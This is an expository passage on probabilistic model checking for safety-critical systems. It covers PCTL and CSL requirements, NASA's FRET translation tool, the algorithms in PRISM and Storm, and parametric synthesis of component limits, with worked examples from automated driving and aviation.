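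PCTL also lacks expected values. Logics with rewards assign a number to each state or transition, for example to count hours of driving, units of energy or missed incursions, and the operator R limits the expected total. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot that may enter a hazardous square at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. No limit on probability can express this, because a run that enters the square ten times counts the same towards the probability as a run that enters it once.

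Risk norms are expected values too. If each step of the pedestrian chain counts as one hour, a norm of 1,000,000 hours becomes

R{time}≥1000000[F collision].

The formula is true in *clear road*, where the expected time is 1,000,100 hours, and false in *pedestrian ahead*, where it is 990,100 hours.

Careless modelling can make this requirement useless, because PRISM treats the expected total as infinite if there is any chance that the system never reaches the target state. If the modeller adds a *scrapped* state, where a vehicle ends its life without having hit anyone, the expected time to a collision becomes infinite. Even a vehicle that hits half the pedestrians it meets then satisfies the norm. Limiting the expected number of collisions in a fixed period avoids this, as long as the period is short compared with the life of the vehicle.

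Time in PCTL advances in whole steps. For continuous time, researchers developed CSL (continuous stochastic logic) in the late 1990s. It applies to continuous-time Markov chains, where each transition has a rate and can happen at any moment. Time bounds can be fractional, such as "within 6.5 hours". In the pedestrian model, encounters no longer have to last a full hour. If they last ten seconds on average, the mean time to a collision exceeds a million hours by only about 17 minutes, rather than by 100 hours as in the chain with hourly steps.

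Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that safety engineers more often choose continuous time when they need a failure rate over a period, and that their requirements are usually fairly simple in either logic. Typical reliability requirements are that a network is available at least 98 percent of the time in the long run, or that the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours.

### Translating requirements from English

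Simple formulas can still be wrong, and software can find only some of the errors. For example, no system can meet both a requirement to brake within 5 steps with a probability of at least 0.5 and a requirement to brake within 10 steps with a probability of at most 0.01. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can find such contradictions in every PCTL formula before anyone builds a model. The problem remains undecidable even for finite-state models.

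Translating requirements from English into logic can also introduce errors. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by extending FRET, an open-source NASA tool. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates them into formulas. Version 3.0 produces the formulas in PRISM's language, which several model checkers can use, according to NASA.

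A FRETISH requirement can have up to seven fields. The scope limits the requirement to a mode of operation, such as automatic take-off, and the condition triggers it. The component is the part of the system the requirement concerns, and it is followed by the word "shall", the probability, the timing and the response. The requirement to detect incursions within ten steps is written as "whenever q_k RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected", where q_k is the variable for an incursion. FRET turns this into the nested PCTL formula above.

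FRET also offers the word "upon", which triggers a requirement only when the condition becomes true or is true at the start. The detector that glare sometimes blinds would satisfy the requirement with "upon" but not with "whenever". The formula for "upon" has to compare each state with the next, and FRET writes it in PCTL*.

### Where to put the probability

Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability field. If the field came just before the response, the probability would apply only to whether an expression is true at a given moment. In a known state the expression is either true or false, so the probability would always be 0 or 1.

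Placing the probability operator at the very beginning of a requirement would apply the probability to the whole requirement, including its condition. A system could then pass because the condition rarely arises. Suppose incursions happen on 1 percent of flights (an invented figure) and the detector is unplugged. On the other 99 percent of flights, "if there is an incursion, the system detects it" is true because there is no incursion. The unplugged detector would therefore meet a requirement that this statement be true with a probability of at least 0.99. Logicians call such a requirement vacuously satisfied.

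They therefore put the field just before the timing, so that the probability covers only the timing and the response. The detector must now succeed with the required probability from every state where the condition triggers the requirement, and an unplugged detector fails if the model contains even one possible incursion. The requirement would still be true if the modeller forgot to include incursions. Checking a second formula, P>0[F incursion], would reveal that mistake.

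A drawback of this position is that a requirement with a condition always sets a limit per event. Engineers who want a limit for the whole mission have to write it differently, for instance with the label *missed*.

### How much FRET can express

To find out how many existing requirements fit into FRETISH, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 of them from four sources:

| Source | Requirements | Expressed |
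|---|---|---|
| Survey of industrial requirements from transport and defence, published in 2008 | 133 | 108 |
| Papers citing that survey | 199 | 175 |
| Public benchmark collection for model checkers | 38 | 30 |
| Aircraft perception system from the aerospace company RTX | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 |

The share is 85 percent with or without the aircraft requirements. It applies only to requirements that PCTL* can express, because Mavridou and colleagues left out those that need long-run averages or rewards. The result therefore provides no evidence about risk norms stated as a mean time between accidents.

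Of the 57 failures, 49 involved features that the older version of FRET already lacked. Most needed the bounded until or a time window that doesn't start at zero, such as the probability that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The bounded until is one of the three basic path operators in PCTL, so its absence is a considerable gap, which Mavridou and colleagues plan to address. The other eight combined several probabilities in ways that FRET doesn't support. An example would be "with a probability of at least 0.9, the system reaches a state from which recovery is certain".

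Most of the 334 requirements were simple. Five patterns covered 70 percent of them, and the most common, with 84 cases, was a limit on the probability that something happens within a given time. Only 14 requirements were restricted to a mode of operation, and half of those came from the 21 aircraft requirements. The low number surprised the engineers at RTX, because modes are common in control software. The published collections may therefore underrepresent what industry needs.

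The aircraft system estimates, among other things, whether the runway is clear during taxiing, take-off and landing. It combines conventional sensors with neural networks, some of which have detectors that flag unfamiliar input. Nineteen of the 21 requirements contain probabilities. FRET could express all of them, but confirming that the formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, with a partner who already knew formal logic. RTX gave positive feedback overall but warned that conditions and modes require more than a beginner's intuition.

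### Errors that validation can and can't catch

FRET supports 560 combinations of scope, condition, probability and timing, each with its own formula. Mavridou and colleagues proved that the translation always produces a grammatically valid formula, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. To test the meaning, they generated more than 7,000 small random Markov chains. For each chain, a separate program determined whether the requirement should be true, and they compared its answer with PRISM's evaluation of the formula.

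The tests revealed an easily overlooked error in an early version, where a requirement for a certain mode applied only if the system eventually left that mode. An aircraft that stayed in automatic take-off mode indefinitely could have missed every incursion without violating the requirement. The error came from using the keyword "optional" instead of "weak" in the language that FRET uses to build its formulas. Both words suggest that the mode might never end, but only "weak" keeps the requirement in force in that case.

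Such tests start from the FRETISH sentence, so they can't reveal that someone wrote the wrong sentence. For example, the English version of P-012, one of the published aircraft requirements, requires the runway intrusion detector to detect an incursion "with probability greater than 0.99%" before the aircraft get too close. The FRETISH version and the formula both require a probability above 0.9999. Taken literally, the English would allow a detector that misses 99 incursions in 100, while the formula allows fewer than one miss in 10,000. The English is presumably a slip for 99.99 percent, the figure in the similar requirement P-017. If the formula had contained the lower figure instead, a model checker would have approved a nearly useless detector.

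P-012 has a subtler problem in the word "before". FRET translates it with the operator R, "release", which is unrelated to the R for rewards:

P>0.9999[incursionDetected R ¬unsafe_sep_distance].

According to PRISM, this is true for a path if the distance stays safe up to and including the moment of detection, or if it stays safe forever. A detector that never reacts therefore gets credit for every incursion that resolves itself. If only one incursion in 20,000 would ever bring the aircraft too close (an invented figure), an unplugged detector would satisfy the requirement. That may be acceptable as a limit on dangerous situations, but the English sentence asks for detection. To demand it, the engineers would have to write

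P>0.9999[¬unsafe_sep_distance U (incursionDetected ∧ ¬unsafe_sep_distance)].

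## How a model checker decides a PCTL requirement

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm decide whether a model satisfies a PCTL formula. In the usual workflow, as Volk and colleagues describe it, engineers write the model in a compact language, often PRISM's, and the checker generates all the states and transitions from it. The checker then calculates the probabilities that the formula refers to and compares them with the formula's limits.

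### From the innermost formula outwards

A model checker works through a PCTL formula from the innermost part outward, finding the set of states in which each part is true. For a label, the model already specifies these states. For ¬Φ, the checker takes the states in which Φ is false, and for Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂, the states in which both Φ₁ and Φ₂ are true. For P⋈p[ψ], it calculates the probability of ψ from every state and keeps the states where that probability meets the limit ⋈p. It can then treat each result like a label when it evaluates the formula that contains it.

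To check the runway requirement, P≥1[G(incursion ⇒ P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])], the model checker first calculates the probability of detection within ten steps from every state. It then adds a label, say *detectable*, to the states where this probability exceeds 0.9999. The requirement becomes P≥1[G(incursion ⇒ detectable)], which is true unless the system can reach a state labelled *incursion* but not *detectable*. In the glare example, the requirement fails because the state labelled both *incursion* and *blinded* is not labelled *detectable*.

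### Graph search and linear equations

For X Φ ("next"), the model checker only has to add up the probabilities of the transitions to states that satisfy Φ. The unbounded until, Φ₁ U Φ₂, takes more work because a path may loop any number of times before it reaches a state that satisfies Φ₂.

The model checker first uses only the transitions between states, not their probabilities. It follows transitions backwards from the states where Φ₂ holds, through states where Φ₁ holds. Any state it doesn't reach has probability 0. It then searches backwards from the states with probability 0, without passing through states where Φ₂ holds. Any state it doesn't reach in this second search has probability 1.

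This is enough to determine the probability of F collision in the earlier chain with hourly steps. Every state can reach *collision*, so none has probability 0, and therefore all have probability 1.

Each remaining state s gets an equation,

x(s) = sum over all states t of P(s,t) × x(t),

where x(s) is the unknown probability and P(s,t) is the probability of a step from s to t. In words, the probability from a state is the average of the probabilities from its possible next states, weighted by how likely each step is.

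Without the graph search, these equations could have many solutions. For example, a state *safe* that only loops back to itself gives x(safe) = x(safe), which is true for any number. Once the search has set x(safe) to 0, the solution is unique. Katoen's lecture course *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* bases the algorithm on this result.

### A sensor that gets two looks

Suppose the vehicle's sensor has time to try twice to detect a pedestrian, and each try fails with probability 0.05. If either try succeeds, the planner fails to request braking with probability 0.001. If the planner does request braking, the brakes fail with probability 0.003. A collision occurs if both tries fail, the planner fails, or the brakes fail.

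| State | Next state if it works | Next state if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| First look | Planning (0.95) | Second look (0.05) |
| Second look | Planning (0.95) | Collision (0.05) |
| Planning | Braking (0.999) | Collision (0.001) |
| Braking | Safe (0.997) | Collision (0.003) |

The graph search gives *safe* the probability 0 and *collision* the probability 1. This chain has no loops apart from those two final states, so the equations can be solved by hand from the end backwards:

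x(braking) = 0.003

x(planning) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.003 = 0.003997

x(second look) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.003997 ≈ 0.0538

x(first look) = 0.95 × 0.003997 + 0.05 × 0.0538 ≈ 0.0065

An encounter begins with the first look, so the vehicle meets P≤0.01[F collision].

The calculation assumes that a miss on the first look doesn't make a second miss more likely, but whatever hid the pedestrian, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is probably still there a moment later. If a first miss makes a second one 50 percent likely, x(second look) rises to about 0.502 and x(first look) to about 0.029. The vehicle then fails the requirement by a factor of almost three, even though the sensor's first look, the planner and the brakes are as good as before. To meet the requirement, the probability of a second miss after a first can be at most about 12 percent.

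The Markov chain can represent this dependence only because *first look* and *second look* are separate states. A modeller who used one state for both would have to give both looks the same probability of a miss. The model checker would not detect this error, because it does not compare the model with how real sensors behave.

Designs are easy to compare if they differ only in their probabilities. *Verified Design of Robotic Autonomous Systems using Probabilistic Model Checking* (Azaiez and Anisi, 2026) compares farm robot designs this way. The states stay fixed, and each design option, such as adding a lidar to a stereo camera, changes some of the transition probabilities. PRISM checks every combination of options against the PCTL requirements, and engineers rank only the designs that pass.

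### Time limits and complexity

For a bounded requirement such as F≤k collision, the software needs no equations. It starts with 1 for *collision* and 0 for every other state, then replaces each state's value with the weighted average of the values of its next states. After k rounds, each value is the probability of a collision within k steps. For the chain with independent looks, the values are:

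| Rounds | Braking | Planning | Second look | First look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.003997 | 0.05095 | 0.00345 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.003997 | 0.05380 | 0.00634 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.003997 | 0.05380 | 0.00649 |

After four rounds nothing changes any more, because every encounter has ended by then.

Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, showed that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the chain. Time limits can still require a lot of computation because each time step needs its own round. Checking a 10,000-hour limit takes 10,000 rounds with one-hour steps but 36 million with one-second steps.

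Solving n equations by ordinary elimination can take around n³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million states. Model checkers therefore often use the same rounds for unbounded requirements, and stop when the values hardly change. This method is called value iteration.

More expressive requirements take more computation to check. For Markov decision processes and the full PRISM logic, which allows the nested path formulas of PCTL*, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a complexity that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the model. Most safety requirements are short, so in practice the size of the model usually matters more.

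### The worst case over all choices

In a Markov decision process, an upper limit must hold for every strategy. Twenty states with two actions each already allow about a million strategies that always choose the same action in the same state. The software doesn't have to try them one by one. It replaces the weighted average with the highest average that any available action gives:

x(s) = maximum over actions a of [sum over t of P(s,a,t) × x(t)].

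For example, the model could have two actions after a first miss, *glare* and *no glare*. The probability of a second miss is 50 percent under *glare* and 5 percent under *no glare*. Nobody controls the glare, so a safety argument has to assume the worse action, which is safe but can reject a good design. Under that assumption, the maximum collision probability is 0.029, and the requirement fails. If the engineers knew that glare was present after 10 percent of first misses, they could put that probability into the model instead. The collision probability would then be about 0.0087, and the vehicle would pass.

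Engineers can also solve such models with linear programming or with policy iteration, which starts from one strategy and improves it until no better one exists. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that most tools use value iteration instead because it is faster and handles larger models. The software can return the worst strategy along with the probability, and here that strategy would point the engineers to glare.

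### Failures per demand and per hour

The planner and brakes in the pedestrian chain fail with a given probability per encounter. Other components can fail at any time, at a rate given per hour. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Güdemann and Ortmeier, 2010) shows how to include both kinds of failure in one model. Each failure gets its own two-state chain, with the states *no* and *yes*, which runs alongside the model of the working system.

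For a failure with a constant rate λ, the step from *no* to *yes* has the probability

p = λ × δt,

where δt is the length of a time step. At a rate of 0.01 per hour and steps of 10 milliseconds, p is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of a failure within k steps is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is close to the exact 1 − e^(−λt) for a time t = k × δt. With the same rate and steps of one second, Güdemann and Ortmeier found a maximum error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, at a point where the failure probability itself was 63 percent.

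The approximation becomes inaccurate if the steps are too long. Long steps also hide the order of events, so if a monitor and the computer it watches both fail within the same step, the model doesn't show which failed first. Changing the step length without recalculating p is even worse. Shortening the step from an hour to a second while leaving p at 0.01 raises the modelled failure rate from about 0.01 to 36 per hour.

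A failure per demand can happen only when something calls on the component, so Güdemann and Ortmeier let the failure chain leave *no* only in a step with a demand. The component has to move in the same step, before the model has determined whether the demand succeeded, so they add an intermediate state that counts as success or failure depending on the outcome. If a backup computer fails to start in 1 of 10,000 attempts, but the modeller instead applies that probability to every 10-millisecond step, the modelled computer has a 45 percent chance of failing in the first minute even if nothing tries to start it.

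### A control system with a backup

Safety engineers have used model checking on real designs for some time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an early study that checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and found what caused the violations. Güdemann and Ortmeier give full figures for a smaller example from the literature, a control system with two sensors, a primary computing unit and a backup.

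Both sensors deliver a reading every 10 milliseconds. The primary unit uses both sensors to calculate an output, while the backup uses only one. A monitor switches to the backup if the primary unit stops producing output. The hazard is a missing output. A model checker without probabilities found eight combinations of failures that can cause it, all of them pairs, such as both sensors failing or the primary unit failing when the backup doesn't start.

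Güdemann and Ortmeier assumed a rate of 0.01 per hour for every failure except failure to start the backup, which has a probability of 0.0001 per demand. They then used PRISM to compute the probability of the hazard within 360,000 steps, or one hour. The result was 2.964375 × 10⁻¹⁷. The computation took about 140 seconds on a 3 GHz computer, mostly because of the number of steps.

Such a low figure deserves suspicion. The primary unit has a 1 percent chance of failing within the hour, and the backup then fails to start in 1 case out of 10,000. If the primary unit stayed broken, these two failures alone would give a probability of about one in a million, more than 30 billion times the published figure. The result is presumably so low because the model treats failures as transient, so most disappear before a second one can do any harm. That assumption may be realistic for a loose connection,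 which can recover within milliseconds, but not for a burnt-out circuit, and the seven digits in the result are no evidence that it holds.

### Iteration that stops too early

Value iteration can stop too early, a flaw that researchers recognised only gradually. The software usually stops when the values change by less than some tolerance, often 0.000001, between iterations, but values that are converging slowly may still be far from the correct values at that point.

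Suppose a fault either causes a collision or disappears, each with a probability of 0.0000001 per time step (invented figures). The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true collision probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000001 after one round. This change is smaller than the tolerance, so the software stops and reports that value. If the tolerance applies to the relative change instead, the software runs for about 900,000 rounds but still stops at 0.083.

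The values start at 0 and rise, so the error always makes a collision probability look lower than it is. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, note that most case studies had converged fast enough to avoid the problem, but that it had also occurred in practical ones. In their small example, the software stops at 0.42 with a tolerance of 0.05, although the true value is 0.5.

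Interval iteration avoids this by calculating a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls. The true probability always lies between the two, and the software stops only when they are close together. In the fault example, the values after one round are 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, so the wide gap shows that the calculation has barely begun. Reaching a gap of 0.000001 takes about 69 million rounds, whereas solving the single equation directly gives 0.5 at once.

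Models with choices need preparation. If a stopped vehicle may wait indefinitely, the upper value for the stopped state can stay at 1 forever, because waiting leads back to the same state and the same value. The software has to find such loops and merge their states beforehand, which takes extra memory.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's method avoids this preparation. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper value slightly above the result, and tests the guess with another round. If no upper value rises, the guess is an upper bound. In their example, the first guess, 0.47, rises to 0.476 and fails. After more rounds with a smaller tolerance, a guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, so the true probability is at most 0.519.

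Even a correct error bound must be small compared with the limit in the requirement. An error of up to 0.000001 is harmless for a limit of 0.01. But the strict limit for *sense* was 0.0000006, so an error that large could put the result on the wrong side of the limit. For such limits, engineers need a much smaller tolerance or one that applies to the relative error.

### Rounding and certificates

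Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits. That is enough to store 2.96 × 10⁻¹⁷, but 1 minus this number rounds to exactly 1. If software calculated the probability that the control system keeps working and subtracted it from 1, the resulting hazard probability would be 0. Rounding errors can also accumulate over millions of rounds or push a result that is very close to its limit to the wrong side.

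One remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them. Another is to calculate with exact fractions. Hartmanns and Kaminski considered exact methods too slow for large models, but Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, found exact policy iteration efficient in practice. It solved many benchmark problems that their best version of interval iteration did not, and vice versa.

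Model checkers can have programming errors too, so Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates that a much simpler program can check. A certificate for an upper bound lists one number per state. The program performs one round of value iteration on these numbers, and if none of them rises, each is a valid upper bound for its state.

For the pedestrian chain with independent looks, someone might claim upper bounds of 0.0031 for *braking*, 0.0041 for *planning*, 0.054 for *second look* and 0.0066 for *first look*, with 0 for *safe* and 1 for *collision*. One round applied to these bounds gives 0.003, 0.0040969, 0.053895 and 0.006595. All four are lower than claimed, so the collision probability is at most 0.0066. This check does not depend on how the person found the bounds. Lower bounds also need evidence that the system can reach the target.

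Chatterjee and colleagues solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems using exact policy iteration or interval iteration with careful rounding. Ordinary rounding had produced many invalid certificates. Adding certificates usually made exact policy iteration take at most twice as long, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, but those with more than 10 million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

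An alternative is to prove that the model checker's code is correct. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues did this for interval iteration, including the rounding, in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), and built the code into mcsta, an existing model checker. On 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, it was about as fast as the unverified versions. Errors in earlier work show why a proof is useful. The description of another improved algorithm in Quatmann and Katoen's *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) contains a small omission that causes problems in only 1 of 78 standard models, and mcsta's earlier code for expected rewards sometimes never finished.

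Neither project verifies the step from the engineers' description to the list of states and transitions. If that step introduced an error, the model checker would give a correct answer about the wrong model.

### Models with too many states

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. If each component can be working, degraded or broken, 12 components have 531,441 combinations and 20 have about 3.5 billion.

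Model checkers reduce the size of a model by exploiting its regularities. Storm can store the transitions as a decision diagram, a graph that represents repeated patterns only once. For the board game that Volk and colleagues use as an example, a diagram with 946 nodes replaces almost 45,000 transitions. Merging states that behave identically reduces the same model's state count by 95 percent. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers have used such techniques to analyse models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states. Less regular systems may not compress nearly as well.

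Software can also simplify a model for one requirement. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, replace certain sequences of transitions with single transitions that leave the probability unchanged. In the pedestrian chain, for instance, *planning* could lead straight to *collision* with probability 0.003997 and to *safe* otherwise, and *braking* would no longer be needed. Their method was often faster than Storm alone, particularly for complex requirements.

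Graphics processors can also speed up checking. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, translate models into the kind of array calculations that these processors perform for machine learning. They tested three types of model in which each state has many possible next states. On the hardest cases that any existing tool could solve, their program was more than 100 times faster than the next best. It handles only requirements with a time limit, and Storm generally needs less memory for models with few transitions per state. The number of states also still grows exponentially with the number of components, so if every component has three states, a hundredfold increase in speed allows for only about four more components.

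### Simulation instead of calculation

Statistical model checking simulates many random runs instead of building the full set of states. The software counts how many runs satisfy the path formula, then uses that count to estimate the probability or test whether it meets the limit. It needs to store only the current state of each run, so the size of the model hardly matters. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider the method particularly suitable for Markov chains and requirements with a time limit. Models with choices are harder, because a simulation has to follow some strategy and the worst one is usually unknown.

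The main cost is the number of runs. To estimate a small probability p to within 10 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 384 ÷ p independent runs:

| Probability to estimate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0065 (pedestrian chain, independent looks) | 59,000 |
| 0.0000006 (strict limit for *sense*) | 640 million |
| 2.96 × 10⁻¹⁷ (control system with a backup) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

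A computer can simulate 59,000 short encounters almost instantly. For the control system, each run would have 360,000 steps, and the simulation would take about 400,000 years even at a million runs per second. PRISM takes 140 seconds.

Engineers can use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed: they make failures more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. If each look in the pedestrian chain misses with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, two misses occur in a quarter of the runs instead of 1 in 400, and each such run counts as a hundredth of a collision. Engineers need some idea of how accidents happen to choose which failures to make more common. If they overlook an important combination of failures, the simulation may rarely or never produce it, and the estimate will probably be too low.

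## Working back from a system requirement to component limits

For the pedestrian chain, the model checker computed a collision probability of 0.0065 from the failure probabilities of the components. Someone choosing a sensor instead starts with the maximum allowed collision probability, 0.01, and wants to know how often the sensor may miss. They could try one miss rate after another, but parametric model checking covers all of them at once. Engineers leave the unknown probabilities in the Markov chain as symbols, called parameters, and the software computes the collision probability as a formula in those parameters.

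In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) recommend working back from a system requirement to component limits early in design, when engineers don't yet know the failure rates. The results can then guide which manufacturer's component they choose.

### Eliminating states

Let m be the probability that the sensor misses the pedestrian on the first look, and c the probability that it misses again after a first miss. Let q be the probability that the planner fails to request braking, and r the probability that the brakes fail. State elimination is the usual way to find a formula for the collision probability in terms of m, c, q and r. It removes one state at a time and adds transitions that bypass the removed state, leaving the collision probability unchanged.

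Removing *braking* gives *planning* a direct step to *collision*. Its probability is b = q + (1 − q)r, because either the planner fails or it works and the brakes fail. Removing *planning* then gives *first look* a step to *collision* with probability (1 − m)b, and *second look* one with probability c + (1 − c)b. Removing *second look* leaves a single step from *first look* to *collision*, with probability

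(1 − m)b + m[c + (1 − c)b] = mc + (1 − mc)b.

Since 1 − b = (1 − q)(1 − r), this is the same as

P(collision) = 1 − (1 − mc)(1 − q)(1 − r).

In other words, the encounter ends safely only if at least one look succeeds, the planner requests braking and the brakes work.

A state that can loop back to itself needs an extra step. Suppose the second image is blurred with probability 0.2, in which case the sensor looks again. Otherwise it detects the pedestrian with probability 0.76 or misses with probability 0.04. The loop must end eventually, so the software deletes it and divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.95 and 0.05. If the loop's probability is a symbol, this division turns the formula into a fraction.

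### Limits for the sensor

With q = 0.001 and r = 0.003, the requirement P≤0.01[F collision] becomes

(1 − mc) × 0.996003 ≥ 0.99, or mc ≤ 0.00603.

The union bound gives almost the same limit. It requires mc + q + r ≤ 0.01, so mc may be at most 0.006. The exact formula allows only 27 more double misses per million encounters.

The limit on a single look is much looser, but how loose depends on c:

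| Probability of a second miss after a first (c) | Highest permitted probability of a first miss (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Same as m | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.006 |

If the second look is as good as the first, the sensor can be allowed to miss almost 8 percent of pedestrians on each look. If whatever hid the pedestrian the first time always hides them again, the limit is back at 0.6 percent.

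The gain therefore comes from modelling the second look, which the method of Krook and colleagues could also do. If their assumption about *sense* required only one detection in two looks, instead of an accurate estimate every time, they could limit mc to 0.006 too. They would also have to prove that the vehicle can still stop when only the second look succeeds.

### Which component matters most

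The formula also shows how sensitive the collision probability is to each component. With m = c = 0.05, one more brake failure per 1,000 encounters causes almost exactly one more collision, while one more first miss causes only about 0.05 more, because the second look usually detects what the first one missed.

This doesn't mean that engineers should work on the brakes first. Sensor misses are more common, so there may be more of them to remove. Halving each failure probability gives a different ranking:

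| Change | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0065 |
| Half as many planner failures | 0.0060 |
| Half as many misses on the first look | 0.0052 |
| Half as many brake failures | 0.0050 |
| Half as many misses on both looks | 0.0046 |

The vehicle's collision probability is 0.0065, which is below the limit of 0.01. If nothing else changed, r could rise to 0.0065, or q to 0.0045, before the collision probability reached that limit. They can't both rise that far, so someone has to decide which manufacturer gets the extra margin.

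Some requirements cannot be met however good the sensor is. Even with m = 0, the collision probability is 0.004. If every failure could lead to an impact above 40 km/h, the system could not meet the 0.000001 limit for such impacts with these brakes and this planner.

Small changes in reliability can matter in other systems too. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that examined slight variations in the reliability of a fault-tolerant circuit's components and found a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

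### Safe, unsafe and undecided regions

The parameter space is the set of all possible combinations of parameter values. With q and r fixed, it is a square with m on one axis and c on the other, and the curve mc = 0.00603 separates the safe combinations from the unsafe ones. With more parameters or with loops, the boundary can be very complicated. The software can approximate it with rectangles that are each entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided.

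In the pedestrian chain, a higher failure probability never helps. The software can therefore classify a rectangle from just two corners, the one with the lowest values and the one with the highest:

| m | c | Range of mc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.005 | Safe |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Unsafe |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.0025 to 0.01 | Undecided |

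The software splits an undecided rectangle and checks the pieces. If it cuts the last one into four equal squares, the square with both values below 0.075 is safe, since mc is at most 0.0056 there. The other three need further splitting. Some area along the curve always remains undecided, so engineers specify how much of the parameter space the result must cover, such as 95 percent.

Safe rectangles are useful because they give each component its own limit, and they also work with four parameters. If m is at most 0.05, c at most 0.1, q at most 0.002 and r at most 0.003, the collision probability is at most 0.00997. Each manufacturer can use its whole allowance without asking what the others have achieved. The curved boundary would permit more combinations, but the manufacturers would have to coordinate.

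Two corners are not enough when one parameter has opposite effects in different states. Suppose the sensor sees an unclear object that is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a shadow, and ignores it with probability y. Ignoring a pedestrian and braking for a shadow each cause an accident with probability 0.02 (invented figures). The total is

0.5 × 0.02 × y + 0.5 × 0.02 × (1 − y) = 0.01,

whatever y is.

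*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes parameter lifting, a method for such cases. It treats y as if it could differ between states, and uses whichever end of the range is worse in each state. This turns the chain into an ordinary Markov decision process, which a standard model checker can solve. For y between 0.1 and 0.9, the method combines 0.9 for pedestrians with 0.1 for shadows, which gives an upper bound of 0.018. If the limit is 0.015, the range is undecided. After a split at y = 0.5, the bound is 0.014 for each half, so both are safe. The method never classifies an unsafe range as safe, but it may need many splits to recognise a safe one.

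### How large the models can be

The time to compute the formula grows only polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parameters. If a system works only when all n of its components work, and each has its own failure probability, the formula for the probability of success is a product of n factors. Multiplied out, it has 2ⁿ terms, or over a million for 20 components.

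Many practical formulas are much smaller. Jansen and colleagues report that software took about 90 seconds to compute one with 4,640 terms for a circuit model with about 300,000 states. The order in which the software removes states matters a lot, and finding the best order is a hard problem. Splitting the model into parts and computing a formula for each can be several orders of magnitude faster.

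Parameter lifting does not need the formula. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), which is earlier than the paper by Junges and colleagues with the same main title, applied it to models with millions of states and thousands of transitions that contain parameters. The same parameter can appear on many transitions, though, and the number of different parameters is a tighter limit. Jansen and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 15, because the number of rectangles grows exponentially with that number. For three models with eight parameters each, the software classified 80 to 90 percent of the parameter space in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds.

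The best method also depends on the model. For a small randomised algorithm with one parameter and 33 states, lifting classified 64 percent of the parameter space within milliseconds but only 2 percent more in the rest of the hour. Software that works directly with the equations reached 99 percent in 15 seconds. For a circuit with two parameters, lifting worked better.

Finding one combination that meets the requirement is often easier than mapping the whole space. Jansen and colleagues describe optimisation methods that start from a guess and improve it step by step, and report that the field had progressed from handling a handful of parameters to thousands. In the pedestrian chain, one such combination is enough to set limits, because any combination with lower values is safe too. In the example with the unclear object, finding a value of y that works generally wouldn't show that higher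 or lower values also work.

### Checking components separately

Parametric model checking still needs a model of the whole system. In *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013), each check involves only one component and an assumption about another. The components are probabilistic automata, which are much like Markov decision processes but can interact through shared actions.

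Under the simplest rule, two components together satisfy the guarantee G if two conditions hold. Component 1 must satisfy an assumption A, such as "a warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8". Component 2 must satisfy G in any environment where A holds.

In the paper's example, a sensor detects a fault and signals a device to shut down. It should send a warning first, but omits it with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, but fails with probability 0.1 without one. The first check confirms that the sensor sends the warning with probability 0.8. The second check leaves the sensor out, and the model checker searches for a sequence of signals that satisfies this assumption but makes the device fail as often as possible. The highest failure probability is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the system works with probability at least 0.98.

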